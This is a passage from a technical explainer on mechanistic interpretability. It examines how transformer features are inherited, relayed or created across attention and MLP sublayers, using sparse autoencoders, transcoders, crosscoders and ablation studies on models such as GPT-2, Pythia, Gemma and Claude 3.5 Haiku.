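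Luger and colleagues give an example of such a feature in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from the word "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and wrote features for Zambia at "a". A later head, which tends to connect places that don't belong together, responded to those features by attending to "a" from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

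Anything this later head wrote on "Ivory" would depend on the Ivory Coast feature already in the stream at that token, even if that feature contributed nothing to the direction of the result. So a target can depend on an inherited feature at the same token even when the linear split attributes the target entirely to attention.

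## How do MLP sublayers turn existing features into new ones?

The MLP is the usual candidate when a layer seems to have combined several features into a new one, because attention can only mix what is already in the stream if its attention weights are held fixed. The MLP can do more because it applies a nonlinear function between its two weight matrices. Without that function, the two matrices would reduce to one, and a single matrix can't compute anything that a later component couldn't already get by taking a dot product with the stream.

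### Why a new feature needs a nonlinear step

Suppose a matrix A transforms the stream x, and a reader then takes the dot product with a direction p. Since

p · (A x) = (Aᵀ p) · x

a reader that used the direction Aᵀp would have got the same number from the original stream. The matrix may move information to a more convenient direction, but it adds nothing that a linear reader couldn't already get.

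A single ReLU neuron can do more. Take the earlier example of the word "python" in a passage about zoos. Let f₁ be 1 when the word is "python" and f₂ be 1 when the passage is about zoos. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each and an offset of −1 computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is a logical AND:

| "python" (f₁) | Zoo passage (f₂) | f₁ + f₂ − 1 | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
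| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron's output weights can then write the result in a third direction, the one for the snake. No linear score g can produce the last column, because every linear score satisfies g(1,1) + g(0,0) = g(1,0) + g(0,1). For an AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

A reader with a threshold can detect the AND without the MLP by firing when f₁ + f₂ exceeds 1.5. An SAE's encoder is such a reader, so an SAE trained on the stream before the MLP could learn a feature for pythons in zoos that the model has not yet computed. The snake feature after the MLP might then look inherited rather than computed by the MLP.

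A weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute some combinations of features. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should fire only when two numbers add up to 5. If it fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the scores for the first two problems have the same total as the scores for the other two. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features compute an AND, such as responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later features for answers that end in 5 receive input from several of these, including the one for numbers ending in 7 and 8.

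Most recent models, including Gemma and Llama, use gated MLPs. Each neuron computes two linear functions of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other. The product is large only when both factors are large, so a gated neuron can compute an AND more directly than an ungated one.

MLPs can also pass features along almost unchanged. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is nearly linear near zero. If a feature of strength 1 is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each neuron receives 0.1 and responds almost linearly. At strength 10, each neuron receives 1, the same input a single neuron would receive from a feature of strength 1. In general, a feature spread over n neurons needs to be √n times as strong for each neuron to respond as nonlinearly as a single neuron would. The same MLP could therefore relay a feature on a token where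 it is weak and transform it on a token where it is strong.

### Early attempts to link input and output features

With one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, the simplest way to link them is a linear fit. Around the end of 2023, researchers tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small model. They predicted each output feature's activation as a weighted sum of the input features' activations, and penalised the weights so that most would be close to zero. One result from layer 1 was

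OF30 = 0.26 IF2797 + 0.23 IF259 + 0.10 IF946

where IF stands for an input feature and OF for an output feature. The input features respond to "former", "old" and "young". The output feature responds to all three words, about half as strongly to "young", so it resembles a weighted OR. Another result was

OF505 = 0.68 IF3021 − 0.21 IF729

Here the first input feature responds to words like "said" in many contexts, and the second responds to them shortly after a quotation. Subtracting the second leaves a feature for "said" with no quotation before it.

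The researchers also compared each linear fit with a small MLP trained to make the same prediction. The difference in error was below 0.001 for 78 percent of output features in layer 1 and for 96 to 99 percent in layers 2 to 5. This cut-off is lenient for rare features, so the figures may understate how much the MLP uses its nonlinear function. If a feature fires with strength 3 on one token in 10,000, a fit that always predicts zero has an average squared error of only 9/10,000, or 0.0009, before any normalisation.

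The fits also start from activations that have already gone through the input SAE's nonlinear rule. If the input SAE has learned the feature for pythons in zoos, the snake feature is a linear function of it, even though computing the snake feature from the stream involves an AND. Because the fits use only activations, they have the same problem with common causes as the correlational AND and OR patterns in GPT-2 small.

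A two-week project in the winter of 2023–24 used the MLP's weights instead. The researchers replaced the MLP with a local linear approximation, which is accurate for inputs close to the one being studied. For an output feature with encoder direction e, they calculated the gradient

n(x) = ∇ₓ [e · MLP(x)]

which is the direction in the MLP's input that raises the feature's score fastest. The dot product of n(x) with an earlier feature's decoder direction estimates how much that feature matters.

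They applied this to a second-layer feature in GELU-2L for quotation marks in Python dictionaries. Many first-layer features contributed, so the method gave no short list of sources. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model's connections were really this dense or whether the SAEs had split its computation in an unhelpful way.

The gradient also changed with the text. Among 48 examples, the average cosine between gradients was 0.70 for the 24 with the highest scores and 0.31 for the 24 with the lowest. The method is therefore better at explaining why a feature fires than why it doesn't. It could also be wrong about which sublayers matter. For a feature that responds to "'t", as in "doesn't", it suggested that attention was irrelevant, but an intervention on attention suggested that it mattered.

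### Training for sparse links

If ordinary SAEs give dense connections, one response is to train them differently. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the input and output SAEs together and penalise the links between them. They measure a link by how much output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly:

J_ij = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j)

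The table of all these values is called the Jacobian. With x and y as the MLP's input and output, the training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Both SAEs use TopK, usually with k = 32, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 links can be nonzero on each token, out of about a billion possible links when each SAE has 32,000 features. Because training computes only those 1,024, a pair takes only slightly longer to train than two ordinary SAEs.

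In Pythia models, the penalty made the links much sparser, with only a small loss in reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. Links were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method detects something the model has learned. When Farnik and colleagues made the penalty too strong, almost all the damage was in the output SAE. The penalty may therefore favour output features with few sources over those that best describe the MLP's output.

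A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but an input feature may matter only when it changes a lot. Farnik and colleagues therefore varied one input feature at a time over a wide range and kept the others fixed. Of 10,000 links between input and output features in Pythia-70M, 88 percent were linear, 10 percent jumped at a threshold and were linear beyond it, and 2 percent had some other shape.

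This supports using the Jacobian for single links, but it doesn't show that the MLP combines features linearly, because changing one feature at a time can miss an AND interaction. Suppose an output feature's activation is f₁ × f₂. For any fixed f₂, the output is linear in f₁, yet it is active only when both inputs are. A researcher could detect such interactions by changing two inputs together and checking whether the effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

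### Transcoders

Transcoders avoid tracing features through the MLP's neurons by replacing the MLP with a wider, sparser network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define one as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it with

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

Here x is the MLP's input and z is the list of feature activations. Each feature is a single ReLU neuron, like the one in the AND example. For example, one feature's encoder could read the directions for "python" and zoos, and its decoder could write the direction for the snake.

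As with SAE features, an earlier transcoder feature i adds its activation times d_i · e_j to the score of a later feature j on the same token. The activation depends on the text, but d_i · e_j is fixed. If an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, the fixed weights can help predict whether a feature for English surnames would too. If the earlier feature is on another token, the product also includes the attention head's matrices and its attention weight.

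To test how informative the links are, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features without reading the text that activated them. For one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the links led back to a semicolon on the current token and, through attention, to an opening bracket, a surname and a year on earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. The feature combined the semicolon with context that attention had brought from the earlier tokens.

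The fixed weights also include the misleading connections that come from superposition. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of co-activation:

adjusted weight = (d_i · e_j) × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the two activations and E is an average over many tokens. For a feature that predicts the names of games, many of the largest unadjusted weights led to unrelated features, and the adjustment removed many of them. But the adjusted weights depend heavily on the co-activation statistics and, like lift, miss features that always turn the target off.

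### Which features does the MLP create?

A transcoder feature can be active even when the MLP created nothing new, because a transcoder has to reproduce everything the MLP writes, including features the MLP only strengthens or relays. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that separates these cases. The encoder reads the residual stream before the MLP, and each feature has two decoder directions, one to reconstruct that stream and one to reconstruct the MLP's output.

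The relative lengths of the two directions show where a feature appears. Lindsey and colleagues found three clear clusters:

| Where the decoder is strong | Likely role of the MLP |
|---|---|
| only the stream before the MLP | leaves the feature alone |
| both | relays or reworks the feature |
| only the MLP's output | creates the feature |

This is close to a direct measurement of which features the MLP carries over from its input, modifies or creates, although the results are preliminary and Lindsey and colleagues don't give the size of each cluster. The new features were often more general than their inputs. For example, one responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its inputs responds to one such word in particular contexts.

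The features found in both places suggest that the direction test may be unreliable. Each feature's two decoder directions were more similar than expected by chance, but the similarity varied widely and was fairly low on average. Lindsey and colleagues think that MLPs relay many features without a nonlinear change but write them in a different direction. If so, a relayed feature could look like a created one in the scores that Laptev and colleagues use.

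The encoder takes only the residual stream before the MLP as input, even for features in the third cluster. These features are new because the MLP gives them a new direction, but a readout with a suitable threshold could have detected them before the MLP.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models closely match a single neuron. The paper calls a feature a neuron feature if its encoder has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with a neuron's input direction and its decoder is at least that similar to the same neuron's output direction.

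These features are rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9 percent in the 1B model to 37.1 percent in the 27B model. Their share of activations was higher, rising from 57.9 to 82.8 percent, because they fire on average more than ten times as often as other features.

A neuron feature has an unusually clear origin because a single neuron both reads the relevant directions and writes the result. Such a feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so it seems to represent the neuron's more selective activations. This fits the finding that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, whereas its weaker activations mix several meanings.

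The other features are harder to connect to the MLP. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, they vary more between training runs, stay closer to their random starting weights and don't match the MLP's Jacobian. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 9,800 features had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, 22,000 had a close match, but only 10,500 were neuron features. Large transcoders therefore also learn thousands of repeatable features that don't correspond to any single neuron.

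Some of these features clearly track phrases in the text. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The example that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the neuron's top example almost never did. The MLP might detect such phrases using many neurons together. Alternatively, the transcoder might detect them with its own threshold, like the SAE that learned to recognise pythons in zoos before the model did.

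Results were similarly mixed when Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Part of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on next-token prediction.

### Features that write to many layers

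Ordinary transcoders describe one layer at a time. If six MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, six transcoders may each have a feature for it. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_(l′≤l) W_dec,(l′→l) a_l′

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ_l approximates that layer's MLP output. W_dec,(l′→l) contains the directions that features from layer l′ write at layer l. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

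On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features that read the residual stream at layer 1. Counting features with separate transcoders would give one created Copenhagen feature and a series of inherited or reworked ones. Counting with the cross-layer transcoder would include only the first step, with the later ones treated as part of its output.

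The shorter account may leave out something the model does. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder can't show this interaction, because its Copenhagen features already write to all the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the model's mechanism.

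They report how well their largest versions reproduce the MLP outputs:

| Measure | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. Still, an average error of 11.5 percent changed half the predictions, partly because errors add up from layer to layer.

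To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error term. This makes the model's output exact, but the origins of the error terms remain unexplained, like those of the "From nowhere" activations in the eight-group count. On one example prompt, the researchers could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 percent with separate transcoders. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, error terms made up nearly everything on the scrambled tokens, so they couldn't trace the features behind the model's refusal.

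Matching the original model's output exactly also doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in the original model and in the version with error terms, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement was much worse over several layers, so links between neighbouring layers are more trustworthy than long chains.

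The advantage of cross-layer transcoders may also depend on the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two kinds of transcoder in an image-classification transformer and reports very similar accuracy. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, and did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

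### One set of features for every layer

Crosscoders go further by reading several layers at once. A token has one activation for each feature, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the stream at every layer:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l x_l + b_enc)

x̂_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

The version that Lindsey and colleagues trained minimises

loss = Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_(i,l)‖

where d_(i,l) is feature i's decoder direction at layer l. The shared SAE from Lawson and colleagues gives a feature the same direction everywhere and a separate activation at each layer. A crosscoder does the opposite, so it can follow a concept whose direction drifts.

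Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented example. Two features are present at five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs for each layer need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder needs 3.

This difference changes how many features count as inherited. Separate SAEs give 11 features to classify, excluding the first layer because the example has no earlier stream to compare it with. The two original features are inherited eight times in total. The third is created once, reworked once when a second MLP adds to it, and inherited once. So 9 of the 11 features, or 82 percent, are inherited. The crosscoder has three features, one of which comes from the other two, and none are inherited.

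With separate SAEs, a feature that lasts for ten layers counts as one creation and nine inheritances, while with a crosscoder it counts once. A high inherited share from separate SAEs may therefore mainly reflect how long features last, so it doesn't show that the model creates few of them.

In an 18-layer model, most crosscoder features strengthened gradually, peaked at one layer, and then gradually faded. The gradual rise could mean that several layers build the feature together, or that one layer creates it and others amplify it. The features' directions were far more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted considerably, even while the features remained strong.

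However, a decoder that writes to many layers doesn't prove that the feature is present in all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this by setting the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and measuring how much each feature's activation changed. They then calculated

coherence = sum of the changes over all layers / largest change at any one layer

With eight layers, this measure ranges from 1, when a feature depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all of them. The average was about 2. The same calculation with decoder lengths instead of changes gave more than 7. So the encoders detect features mostly from one or two layers, even though the decoders make them look spread over nearly all eight.

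A feature that appears once in a crosscoder may therefore be a local feature whose decoder also predicts the other layers. Demou and colleagues trained a modified crosscoder that hides random layers from the encoder and makes features share patterns across layers. This roughly doubled average coherence in four language models. High-coherence features tended to represent concepts such as US states, while low-coherence features responded to surface patterns such as digits. But hiding layers also favors features that persist across layers, so this version may understate how many features are local.

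### Following features along the stream alone

Researchers can also link features from layer to layer without modelling the sublayers. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this for three image models in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained SAEs on the residual stream after every layer and used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects the model's answer through each feature in the next layer. They averaged over the parts of the image because a full map of the interactions among its hundreds of tokens would be unreadable.

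Starting from the final layer, they kept the most important features and worked backward. They then measured how much of the model's score for the correct kind of object these features preserved, averaged over selections of different sizes:

| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% |

The features also changed with depth, from colours and lines in early layers to parts of objects in later ones. One feature in layer 5 of ViT responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The method can identify the layer 4 features that matter for this feature. But each link combines everything that happens between the two layers, so the method can't show whether attention gathered the parts of the forehead from across the image or an MLP combined them at one position.

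## What happens to a feature when its supposed source is removed?

Similar directions, co-activation and gradients can suggest that one feature is the source of a second. A removal experiment checks this by running the model again without the supposed source and measuring how much of the second feature is left. Three studies of language models have done this with features from neighbouring layers. They differ in what they removed and in how large a change they counted as an effect.

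### Removing one stream feature at a time

Balcells and colleagues removed features to check whether their co-activation measures for GPT-2 small reflect causal effects. For each pair of features in adjacent dictionaries, they ran a batch of text through the model and recorded the later feature's activations. They then reran the text, encoded the residual stream with the earlier SAE, set the earlier feature to zero, decoded the result, and added back the SAE's reconstruction error before passing the stream on. They measured the effect as the absolute value of the average change in the later feature's activation.

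Adding back the error is important because an SAE never reproduces the stream exactly. Without this step, swapping the stream for its reconstruction would change later features even if nobody had removed anything. With it, the altered stream is

x̂ − f d + (x − x̂) = x − f d

where f and d are the removed feature's activation and decoder direction. The procedure therefore subtracts one feature's contribution from the model's own vector and leaves the rest alone.

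For each of their four measures, Balcells and colleagues split the range of scores into ten bins and sampled ten pairs per bin at each of the 11 steps between dictionaries. The average effect rose with every measure, and they conclude that the measures are at least weak indicators of causal effect. The relationship was weak for Pearson correlation and weakest for Jaccard similarity.

The result may be partly due to measuring changes in raw activation, since maximum activations vary widely between features. Removing the only source of a feature that fires at 2 changes it by 2, while removing a minor source of a feature that fires at 40 might change it by 4. Dividing each change by the later feature's usual activation would have made the effects comparable.

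A large effect also doesn't show which route it took. When a feature leaves the earlier stream, the target's pre-activation p changes by

change in p = −f (e · d) + e · Δa + e · Δm

where e is the target's encoder direction, and Δa and Δm are the resulting changes in the attention and MLP outputs. The first term is what the feature contributed simply by staying in the stream. The other two come from the sublayers that read it. A large total is what one would expect if the target is inherited, but also if the MLP creates it from the earlier feature. Researchers could calculate the first term from the weights and the activation, then subtract it to see how much of the effect went through the sublayers.

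### Removing matched predecessors in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues removed sources from the attention and MLP outputs as well as from the residual stream. They used up to 25 active target features for each of 175 tokens at layers 6, 12 and 18, and skipped any target without an active matching source. They subtracted the source's contribution only at the target's token, then ran the rest of the layer.

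They report two results for each group of targets. The success rate is the share of targets with an active predecessor that stopped firing. The activation change is

1 − (new activation / old activation)

which is 1 if the target falls silent and 0 if nothing happens to it.

Removing the closest match by decoder cosine silenced the target far more often than removing a random choice from the five closest. The success rate only includes cases where the predecessor was active, so inactive random choices don't explain the difference. The comparison also understates the difference, because the random choice is sometimes the closest match. When the source was in a sublayer, removing all five candidates worked about as well as removing only the closest. Removing all five helped more when a stream match and a sublayer match were both active, so the closest match probably misses some sources in those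 cases.

Some of this success follows from arithmetic alone, because a close match in the stream usually has a large e · d, and subtracting it lowers the target's score unless the sublayers make up the difference. The experiment also shows whether the score falls far enough to turn the target off once the sublayers' outputs have changed in response.

Predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence, which Laptev and colleagues attribute to the stream's role as the model's main communication channel. Removing one active match had less effect on targets with active matches at more than one site than on targets with only one match. Most targets with active matches at more than one site stopped firing only after all of those matches were removed.

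Laptev and colleagues describe this as circuit-like behaviour, but it doesn't show that the target requires both sources. If neither match can activate the target alone, removing either one deactivates it. If the matches contribute, for example, 2.4 and 2.2 and the threshold is 2.0, either is sufficient, and only removing both deactivates the target. The mixed groups look more like the second case. It is also possible that each match represents only part of what its site contributes, so removing the match leaves the rest in place.

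The sources in mixed groups often weren't independent either. When a target had both a stream match and a sublayer match, and Laptev and colleagues removed the stream match, the sublayer match stopped activating about as often as the target did. In those cases the sublayer match depended on the stream match, so the two sources were partly a single source that affected the target both directly and through the sublayer.

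In many cases, a target was as likely to stay active without any active match as to stop firing. Targets that stayed active this way moved into the "From nowhere" group, and something the matching had missed must have kept them active. A few targets also seemed to gain an attention match after an MLP match was removed, which is odd because attention runs before the MLP in Gemma. Laptev and colleagues regard this as sporadic behaviour. Small rounding differences between the two runs could also cause it when a match is right at its threshold.

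They also tried multiplying predecessors by a factor r instead of removing them. The target's activation fell nonlinearly, which they interpret as a sign that other pathways still carry the information. But a threshold is enough to explain the nonlinearity without other pathways. If a predecessor supplies 1.5 of a target's score of 2.6 and the threshold is 2.0, then r = 0.8 lowers the activation by 12 percent, to 2.3. At r = 0.5 the score is 1.85, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to zero.

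The experiment removed the feature at only one token, so attention could still read it from earlier tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about targets whose source was on another token.

### Combinations of features in Pythia-160M

Droste and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments. They built a "transition atlas", a ranked list of feature combinations. In each combination, a stream feature from after layer 7 of Pythia-160M and an MLP feature from layer 8 may jointly produce a target feature from after layer 8.

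Each of the three dictionaries has 33,024 features, which gives about 36 trillion possible combinations. To narrow these down, Droste and colleagues ran the model on 20 million tokens and kept, for each token, only the combinations with the largest values of

|activation of stream feature × activation of MLP feature × Δz|

where Δz is the target's activation with the MLP output minus its activation without it. This left 199 million candidates. Minimum counts for activations and co-activations, along with further pruning, reduced them to 262,735. The researchers ranked these by their interaction score, which is high when the target is more active with both features present than their separate averages would predict.

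They then tested every remaining combination on 4 million tokens. Wherever the stream feature s and the MLP feature u were both active, they subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output and encoded the resulting stream again. The size of the effect is

A = (E[z | s, u] − E[z̃ | s, u]) / standard deviation of z

where z is the target's normal activation, z̃ is its activation after the removal, and both averages cover the tokens where s and u are active. An effect is strong if A is at least 2 or at most −2.

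Their published counts give the following breakdown by the decoder cosine between the MLP feature and the target:

| Cosine of MLP feature and target | Combinations | Strong effects | Share with strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,644 | 1,622 | 61.3% |
| below 0.5 | 256,880 | 34,249 | 13.3% |
| all | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |

Selecting combinations with a cosine of at least 0.7 finds strong effects with high precision but low recall. Most of the selected combinations have strong effects, but they account for only 5.9 percent of all strong effects. Combinations with lower cosines account for the rest because there are 81 times as many of them as there are selected combinations, even though only 14 percent of them have strong effects. Also selecting combinations with a high cosine between the stream feature and the target raises recall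 to only 12 percent.

The result for Gemma 3 4B was weaker. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6 percent of the strong effects, and Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 combinations.

For Gemma they also ranked combinations by cosine instead of applying a cut-off. The 30,000 combinations with the highest cosine between MLP feature and target included 68.2 percent of the strong effects. The top 30,000 by cosine between stream feature and target included only 13.8 percent, hardly better than chance, since 30,000 is 13.0 percent of the candidates. So the cosine with the MLP feature was quite informative in Gemma when it didn't have to reach 0.7. Ranking by the MLP feature's cosine might also have found strong effects among the 201,198 combinations that nobody tested.

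### What the strong effects show

Droste and colleagues conclude that most strong effects are better described as interactions between the stream feature and the MLP feature than as matches between two directions. The main experiment doesn't test this, because it removes only the MLP feature and uses the stream feature to select which tokens to include.

The arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Nothing else in the layer runs between the MLP output and the target's encoder. Unless the SAE rescales its input, removing the MLP feature changes the target's score by exactly

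−f_u (e · d_u)

where f_u and d_u are the MLP feature's activation and decoder direction. The stream feature does not appear in this expression. It can influence f_u, and it can help keep the target near its threshold, but the experiment doesn't measure either effect.

Given this expression, strong effects at low decoder cosines may also have more ordinary causes. An MLP feature with an activation of 20 adds 4.0 to the target's score even if e · d_u is only 0.2. The target's encoder direction may also be closer to d_u than its decoder direction is. Because these SAEs use TopK, removing one feature can also push the target into or out of the top 100 by changing other features' scores. A weights-only test using e · d_u might detect many of the effects that the decoder cosine misses.

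Researchers could test whether the stream feature matters by removing the MLP feature on tokens where the stream feature is inactive and checking whether the effect is smaller. They could also remove each feature separately and then both together.

Another problem is that the atlas can count the same pair more than once. If one MLP feature strongly affects one target, and 40 different stream features are often active at the same time, the atlas can record 40 strong effects. Droste and colleagues do not report how many distinct pairs of MLP feature and target account for the 38,125. If pairs with low cosines appear in more combinations than pairs with high ones, the 88.0 percent figure overstates the share of influential pairs that a cosine cut-off would miss.

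Candidate selection favours large values of Δz, so the atlas leaves out targets that the MLP hardly changed, including most simply inherited ones, and can't be used to estimate what share of features are inherited. Δz also measures the effect of the whole MLP output, so it doesn't distinguish between the MLP features active on a token. Many candidates probably include an MLP feature that happened to be active, which would help explain why 85.5 percent of candidates had no strong effect.

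The word "strong" needs some care too. An effect of two standard deviations sounds large, but the standard deviation covers all tokens, and the target is silent on most of them. If a target fires on a fraction q of tokens, always with strength c, its standard deviation is

c √(q (1 − q))

With 100 of 33,024 features active per token, the average feature fires on 0.3 percent of tokens. Its activation then has a standard deviation of 0.055c, so two standard deviations are only about 11 percent of its active value, c. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, the figure is 2 percent. Real activations vary in strength, which raises these figures somewhat.

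Because A is an average over tokens, a score of 2 can also arise in different ways. The average target might lose 11 percent of its activation on every token tested, or it might be active on only one in nine of those tokens and lose all of its activation there. The share of activation lost, which Laptev and colleagues used, would be easier to interpret.

A smaller test gives better evidence that the stream features affect the MLP features. Droste and colleagues took the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of a stream feature and an MLP feature, removed the stream feature and measured the change in the MLP feature over 500,000 tokens. In 3,765 pairs (91.9 percent), the MLP feature fell by at least two standard deviations. The median fall was 40.6 standard deviations. An average feature that had the same strength whenever it was active would fall by only about 18 if it lost all its activation. The affected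 MLP features must therefore be rarer than average, or unusually strong on the tested tokens, and many probably lost most of their activation.

This test is easier to interpret in Pythia-160M. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) notes that the model's attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, so both read the residual stream as it was before the layer. Layer 8's attention therefore can't have carried the change to layer 8's MLP, as it could have in Gemma.

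Still, it doesn't follow that the stream feature produces the target. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains that this kind of dependence need not carry over from one step to the next. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and he survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a stream feature might add 0.5 to a target's score through the MLP and subtract 0.5 directly, so removing it would weaken the MLP feature but leave the target unchanged.

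The ranking may even miss the simplest chains from stream feature to MLP feature to target. If the MLP feature fires only when the stream feature does, then E[z | s, u] equals E[z | u], and the interaction score reduces to

(E[z] − E[z | s]) / standard deviation of z

This value is negative whenever the target is more active than usual on the stream feature's tokens, so a stream feature that the MLP feature always depends on would rank low.

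### Redundant sources and self-repair

A removal experiment can also miss a real source. If either of two features is enough to keep a target active, an experimenter who removes them one at a time and records only whether the target fires would conclude that neither matters. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Mueller argues that it systematically biases studies that remove one component at a time.

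In a well-studied example from GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute much of the prediction of "Mary" after text like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

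Gong and colleagues look for backups by comparing two removals:

growth = effect of removing u after removing the main heads − effect of removing u alone

Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the removal scored 0.941 at placing the known backups above other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by the effect of removing each head alone scored 0.603. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the growth score to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. The same method could help with targets that stay active after their best match is removed. Researchers could leave that match out and search for features whose removal now has a larger effect.

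Studies use the word "redundancy" for different patterns, which imply different things about a feature's origin. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) measures how removing related SAE features together changes later features. For 20 pairs, the joint effects were smaller than the sums of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. If the two features in a pair were backups for each other, the ratio should be above 1, because removing either one would have a small effect and removing both would have a large one. A ratio below 1 suggests that the separate removals do some of the same damage. If a later feature needs both sources, removing either one silences it completely, so the ratio is 0.5.

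Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model change their output after a removal and so make up for the loss, whereas redundancy can exist before any intervention. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. They found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from normalisation, because removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so rescaling amplifies what remains.

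These studies measured next-token predictions, so many later components could compensate for the removal. Fewer can do so in an experiment within one layer. If researchers remove an MLP feature and read the target straight after the MLP, nothing later in the layer can compensate, so self-repair can't have hidden any sources in the main Pythia experiment. The MLP can compensate for a removed attention feature in Gemma, and both sublayers can compensate for a removed stream feature. In the earlier equation, self-repair means that e · Δa and e · Δm are positive and offset part of the loss from −f (e · d).

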